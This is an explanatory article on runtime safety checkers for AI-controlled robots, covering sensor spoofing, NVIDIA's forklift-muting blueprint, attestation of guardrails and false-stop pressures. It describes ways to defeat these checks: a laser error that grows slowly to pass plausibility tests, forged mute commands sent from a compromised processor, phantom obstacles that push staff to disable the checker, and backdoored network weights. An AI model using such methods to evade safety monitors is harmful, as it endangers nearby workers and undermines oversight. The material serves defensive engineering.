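Some glitch detectors measure the supply voltage only at intervals, so they can miss a brief disturbance even when it reaches them. Saß and colleagues got past one of this type by replacing a longer voltage drop with two shorter ones, although this made the fault less likely to succeed. A detector must also suit the machine, because a false alarm that stops a drone's processor in flight could cause the crash the checker is supposed to prevent.

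Redundant checks force the attacker to cause more faults, which can multiply the work many times over, as the NXP results show. They help only if the designer protects the whole path from the check to the action. Muench succeeded because the protection ended one function too early. It is also risky for the start-up code to store "approved" as 1 and "rejected" as 0, because one changed bit turns a rejection into an approval. Two long patterns that differ in many bits are safer, provided the code treats every other pattern as a rejection.

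Certification shows how much of this an independent laboratory has tested. The first level of PSA Certified, a scheme for connected devices that Arm helped to found, relies on a questionnaire. At the second level, a laboratory tests resistance to software attacks, and the third adds physical attacks such as fault injection. Common Criteria, an older international scheme, rates an attack by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it requires. A certificate from either scheme therefore indicates resistance to a certain amount of effort. Laboratories can also miss attacks. The STMicroelectronics TPM that leaked its signing key through timing had passed a formal certification. A robot maker also has to check which parts a certificate covers, because a certificate for a discrete TPM doesn't cover the wires connecting it to the processor.

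## What a well-isolated checker can still get wrong

The robot can still hurt someone even if every defence described so far works: the robot starts the approved safety checker, nobody can change or delay the checker, and every motor command passes through it. The checker only applies a fixed rule to sensor readings, and either the rule or the readings may be wrong.

### A false distance

Imagine a faster warehouse robot that can reach 4 metres per second, with the same brakes and the same 0.1-second delay. A person stands 1.5 metres away, but the scanner reports 3 metres. The stopping-distance rule then allows

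*v*_max = √(0.04 + 12) − 0.2 ≈ 3.27 metres per second

The correct limit is 2.26. Even if the next reading is right and the checker brakes at once, the robot covers 0.33 metres before the brakes grip, which leaves 1.17 metres for slowing down. It hits the person at

√(3.27² − 2 × 2 × 1.17) ≈ 2.45 metres per second

If the robot is travelling at its permitted limit and its brakes take effect before the collision, the delay cancels out and the impact speed is √(2*a* × error), where the error is the difference between the reported and true distances. An error of 10 centimetres gives an impact speed of 0.63 metres per second.

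A laser scanner measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return, and each 1.5 metres of distance adds 10 billionths of a second. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker can synchronise with a scanner using a light sensor, then send it pulses with a chosen delay. The attacker can make the scanner detect objects that don't exist, misplace real ones or miss them. Heat, wear, drifting calibration and an unreliable power supply can also corrupt readings.

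Sensor authentication protects the connection between the scanner and the checker. The scanner attaches a code computed from a secret key to each reading, so the checker can detect a reading that an intruder forged or changed on the way. But the attacker's laser pulse enters the scanner before it computes the code, so the false distance arrives with a valid code.

A second scanner helps if only one of them is wrong. The checker can use the shorter of the two distances, so the robot goes too fast only if both scanners overestimate. But two scanners of the same model may both miss a glass door, and one laser attack may mislead both. A radar or ultrasonic sensor works on a different principle and is less likely to fail in the same situation. With either pairing, using the shorter distance means that either sensor can stop the robot by mistake.

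The checker can also test whether a reading is physically plausible. If the robot moves at up to 4 metres per second and a person at up to 2, the distance between them can change by at most 12 centimetres in the 20 milliseconds between readings. A jump from 1.5 to 3 metres fails this test. A sudden drop may be real, because people step out from behind shelves, so the checker should accept a shorter distance immediately but treat a sudden increase as suspect. An attacker can get around the test by adding an error that grows by 5 centimetres with each reading. The change usually stays within the limit, and after 30 readings, or 0.6 seconds, the error has reached 1.5 metres.

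### Rules that leave out the danger

The stopping-distance rule assumes that the person stands still. Suppose the original robot is travelling at its top speed of 2 metres per second towards someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. Every reading is correct, and the checker brakes when they are 1.2 metres apart, as the rule requires. The robot still hits the person about a third of a second later, at about 1.5 metres per second.

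Engineers can fix this mistake because walking speed has a reasonable upper limit. The person covers 1.76 metres in the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the rule should require 2.96 metres instead of 1.2. The robot will then rarely reach full speed in a busy aisle.

Other harms build up over many commands. Suppose the planner drives the robot slowly towards a person, who keeps backing away until they are trapped between the robot and a shelf. No command breaks the stopping-distance rule, because the rule allows some movement at any distance above zero. A minimum distance would keep the robot from touching the person but might still leave them trapped. To prevent that, the checker would need a map of the surroundings and a definition of an escape route.

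Simplex catches some harmful sequences by testing whether the machine can still recover, but the test covers only dangers that the engineers included in their description of the machine's state. A syringe pump's checker can add up the dose because the harm depends on one measurable quantity.

Many harms have no measurable quantity that a checker can compare against a limit. A household robot that hands a child a knife may make exactly the same movement as one that hands an adult a spoon, with speed, joint angles and grip force all within limits. Physical contact does have published limits. Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. They say standards are still forming for what they call behavioural safety, which concerns harm caused by a robot's own decisions rather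 than by a broken part.

The same gap remains if an attacker has tampered with the training data. Feng and colleagues describe a hidden behaviour in a network's weights that appears only when the robot encounters a particular scene. The checker blocks the resulting action only if that action breaks one of its limits.

To refuse the knife, the checker would have to recognise both the knife and the child. Even a simpler rule, such as "slow down for people but not for pallets", requires it to tell people from pallets. A laser scanner supplies only distances, so the designer will probably use a neural network to recognise them, and that network usually runs outside the protected area.

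### NVIDIA's trailer-loading example

An autonomous forklift has its own safety system, which slows or stops it near obstacles. Inside a trailer, this system can mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles and reduce the forklift to a crawl. NVIDIA offers a reference design, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, that uses cameras in the building to decide when to mute the forklift's own system. It works as follows:

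1. Neural networks detect and track people and forklifts in the camera images.
2. Software turns their movements into events, such as a person crossing a line at the trailer's entrance or stepping into a restricted zone around it.
3. Another program combines the events from several cameras and discards those that arrive too late.
4. A decision program mutes the forklift's safety system or reactivates it.

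According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision program tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer with it, and whether anyone is in the restricted zone. It mutes the safety system only if the forklift is inside, the count is zero and the zone is empty. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that on IGX Thor, this program can run on the safety island while the programs that collect and combine the events stay on the main processor.

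The rule is short enough for an engineer to verify completely, but it depends on the count. The program adds one when it receives an event for a person entering and subtracts one for a person leaving. Suppose two workers walk in side by side and the network registers only one. The count is 1, so the forklift's safety system stays on. When one worker leaves, the count drops to 0. If the restricted zone is clear, the decision program now mutes the safety system while the other worker is still in the trailer, even though the isolation has held and the program has followed its rule.

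One of NVIDIA's safeguards is a separate program that checks each camera's health by comparing its image quality with a baseline recorded earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*. The program can detect a blocked or fogged lens, a lost connection, and images unlike those in the baseline. The decision program rejects messages that are damaged, repeated or out of sequence. After a serious fault, such as losing contact with the software that sends it events, the decision program reactivates the forklift's safety system and keeps it on until someone requests a release after the fault has cleared.

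These safeguards detect broken equipment better than they detect a wrong judgement. A sharp, well-lit image passes the health check even if the network overlooks a worker crouching behind a pallet. Some equipment faults can also slip through:

- *One bad camera.* NVIDIA's launch article describes a degraded camera as enough to bring back the forklift's own safety system. In the documentation, the decision program discards events from a camera marked as faulty, and only the failure of all relevant cameras locks the system in its safe state. If only the faulty camera covers the place where a worker enters, the program may never count that worker.
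- *Lost messages.* The software silently drops messages that it cannot read. An unreadable message about a person entering has the same effect as an empty doorway, because neither produces an event.
- *A fault in the AI software.* A new program checks whether the AI software itself is working. If it reports a fault, the decision program stops acting on events but does not switch to the safe state, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. If the forklift's safety system is already muted, this fault alone does not reactivate it. NVIDIA calls this feature a preview and has not validated it for safety use.

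A person has to check the trailer before requesting a release, because NVIDIA warns that the decision program tests only for its own faults and does not monitor the work area. In the reference software, restarting the program that receives the commands also triggers a release request, even if nobody has checked the trailer.

An intruder who controls Linux on the main processor could send the safety island false events indicating that everyone has left, without having to fool the cameras. The island's decision also travels back through a program on Linux, in a 64-byte message with a checksum but no cryptographic code. Unless the network adds its own protection, the intruder could send the mute command directly. This arrangement protects the decision program but does not provide complete mediation.

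TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer-loading concept. The current software, version 1.3, is an early-access release, and NVIDIA advises against using some of its features in production. Customers adapt the decision program to their own equipment, so a finished product may not have the faults described here. A customer still needs to know how often the cameras miss people in its own building. NVIDIA supplies a tool that runs the system in a simulated warehouse, where the position of every person is known, and scores whether the alarm starts and ends at the right moment. These tests can reveal logic errors and some missed detections, but simulated workers may be easier to recognise than real ones.

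### A neural network inside the secure world

Moving the network into the secure world would stop an intruder in Linux from changing its weights or its answers, but on a microcontroller the network may not fit. A small detector with 3 million parameters takes up 3 megabytes at one byte per parameter, and the smaller warehouse robot's chip has 4.2 megabytes of on-chip memory for everything. The designer can store the weights in external memory but then has to protect that memory too.

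The network also needs the accelerator, which the planner is already using. If the secure world takes over the accelerator permanently, the planner has to run on the processor core or send its work through secure software. If the secure world and the planner take turns, secure software has to clear the accelerator's memory and settings at each handover and end the planner's turn in time for the next check. In both cases, the accelerator's driver and the software that runs the network become part of the trusted computing base, even though they are the kind of software the checker was supposed to guard against. The checker is also no longer a few lines that engineers could verify.

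Isolation does not make the network's answers correct. Someone wearing a pattern designed to confuse the detector can fool it equally well whether it runs in the secure world or the normal world. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacks and defences for AI models that run on the user's device. About a third of the attack papers concerned such misleading inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers dealt with model theft. Defences against misleading inputs may exist in work outside the review's scope. Still, the review suggests that researchers in this field have mostly tried to protect the model from the user, which does not meet a robot maker's need to protect people from the model's mistakes.

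A designer can still use a neural network safely if it can only make the checker stricter. The robot's speed limit is then

*v*_limit = min(*v*_rule, *v*_network)

where *v*_rule comes from the laser scanner and the stopping-distance rule. If the network recognises a child, it can lower the limit. If it overlooks the child, the scanner's limit still applies, and if it mistakes a pallet for a child, the robot only loses time. This network can stay in the normal world, because an intruder who controls it can slow the robot but cannot raise the limit.

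In the trailer example, the network instead removes a protection, so failing to detect a person can lead directly to an injury. The stricter-only design would not let the forklift work there, because the forklift's own system would still stop it beside the cargo. NVIDIA's approach gains speed by relying on the cameras, and a customer has to decide whether the cameras are reliable enough to justify that.

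### Proving which guardrail ran

Attestation can show that a neural checker was the approved one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, using AI agents that people access over the internet. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's requests, actions or answers. A developer may claim to use a well-known guardrail but leave it out to save money, and users have no way to tell.

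The agent and the guardrail run in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. For each answer, the environment signs a statement containing a hash of the guardrail program and a hash of the question and answer. A user can check the first hash against the published program and the second against the conversation. The developer's instructions to the agent stay secret.

The method detected every forgery in tests that changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times. Running inside the environment made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each signature added about 100 milliseconds. The rented computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

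The same experiments show that the signature is weak evidence of safety. One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On a set of test conversations, it caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. A user would have received a valid proof for each unsafe example it missed.

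Jin and colleagues add that the guardrail's code must be public for users to check the hash, so a dishonest developer can study it and look for harmful answers that it accepts. A flaw in the surrounding program might also let the agent bypass the guardrail. The language models ran on outside services, so the signature covered the program that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise their method as proof of safety.

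A TPM quote can show a warehouse operator that a robot started the approved checker, but the operator needs separate test results to know how well that checker works. A text guardrail would also be too slow for the robot's control loop. Llama Guard took an average of 547 milliseconds per check, and at full speed the robot could travel 1.1 metres in that time.

### What a narrow rule still prevents

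The checker is still worth including despite these failures. A checker that cannot recognise children or knives can still keep a household robot from swinging its arm at full speed. In the warehouse, if the readings are correct, the checker keeps the robot from running into a person who is standing still, whatever the planner does. These are among the worst things that a compromised or malfunctioning AI component could do, and the checker prevents them without needing to identify the cause.

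The simplest limits need the least information. A fixed speed cap requires only a wheel encoder and would have prevented the collision in the first example. At its original top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot stops within 1.2 metres, so the person at 1.5 metres is safe even though the scanner reads 3 metres. A cap also makes the remaining collisions less severe, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. A 100-kilogram robot has 200 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second but only 12.5 at half a metre per second.

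The practical problem with very cautious limits is false stops. The warehouse checker runs 180,000 times an hour. If one check in 100,000 wrongly stops the robot, that makes about 14 false stops in an eight-hour shift. If a person is in real danger once a month, the staff will see hundreds of false stops for every useful one, and somebody will look for a way to switch the checker off.

Engineers are also tempted to relax checks that cause frequent stops. Nesti and colleagues reduced their rover's side limits to avoid constant stops. NVIDIA's trailer design exists because the forklift's own safety system stops too often. The design's receiving program raises an alarm when regular signals from the decision program stop arriving. The alarm takes about 55 seconds by default, but the sample commands in the *Deployment Guide* raise the delay to roughly nine minutes. NVIDIA tells customers to use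 the longer setting only to keep a demonstration running over a poor connection, but anyone who copies the commands without reading the note will have the longer delay in production.

An attacker can exploit this impatience by using laser pulses to create phantom obstacles until the staff disable the checker themselves.

Waiting for two bad readings in a row removes most brief, random errors, but it adds 4 centimetres of travel at full speed. It also does not help with reflections from a shiny floor, which may last for seconds. Slowing down before stopping makes each false alarm less disruptive. In NVIDIA's other example, which measures the distance between a person and a humanoid robot, the robot slows down at 2 metres and stops at 1 metre.

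Staff will sometimes need to override the checker, for instance to move a robot that has stopped against a shelf. The designer can provide a key switch, wired to a secure pin, that allows movement at walking pace for one minute and records each use. This is safer than a software setting that turns the checker off completely, because people tend to forget to turn it back on.
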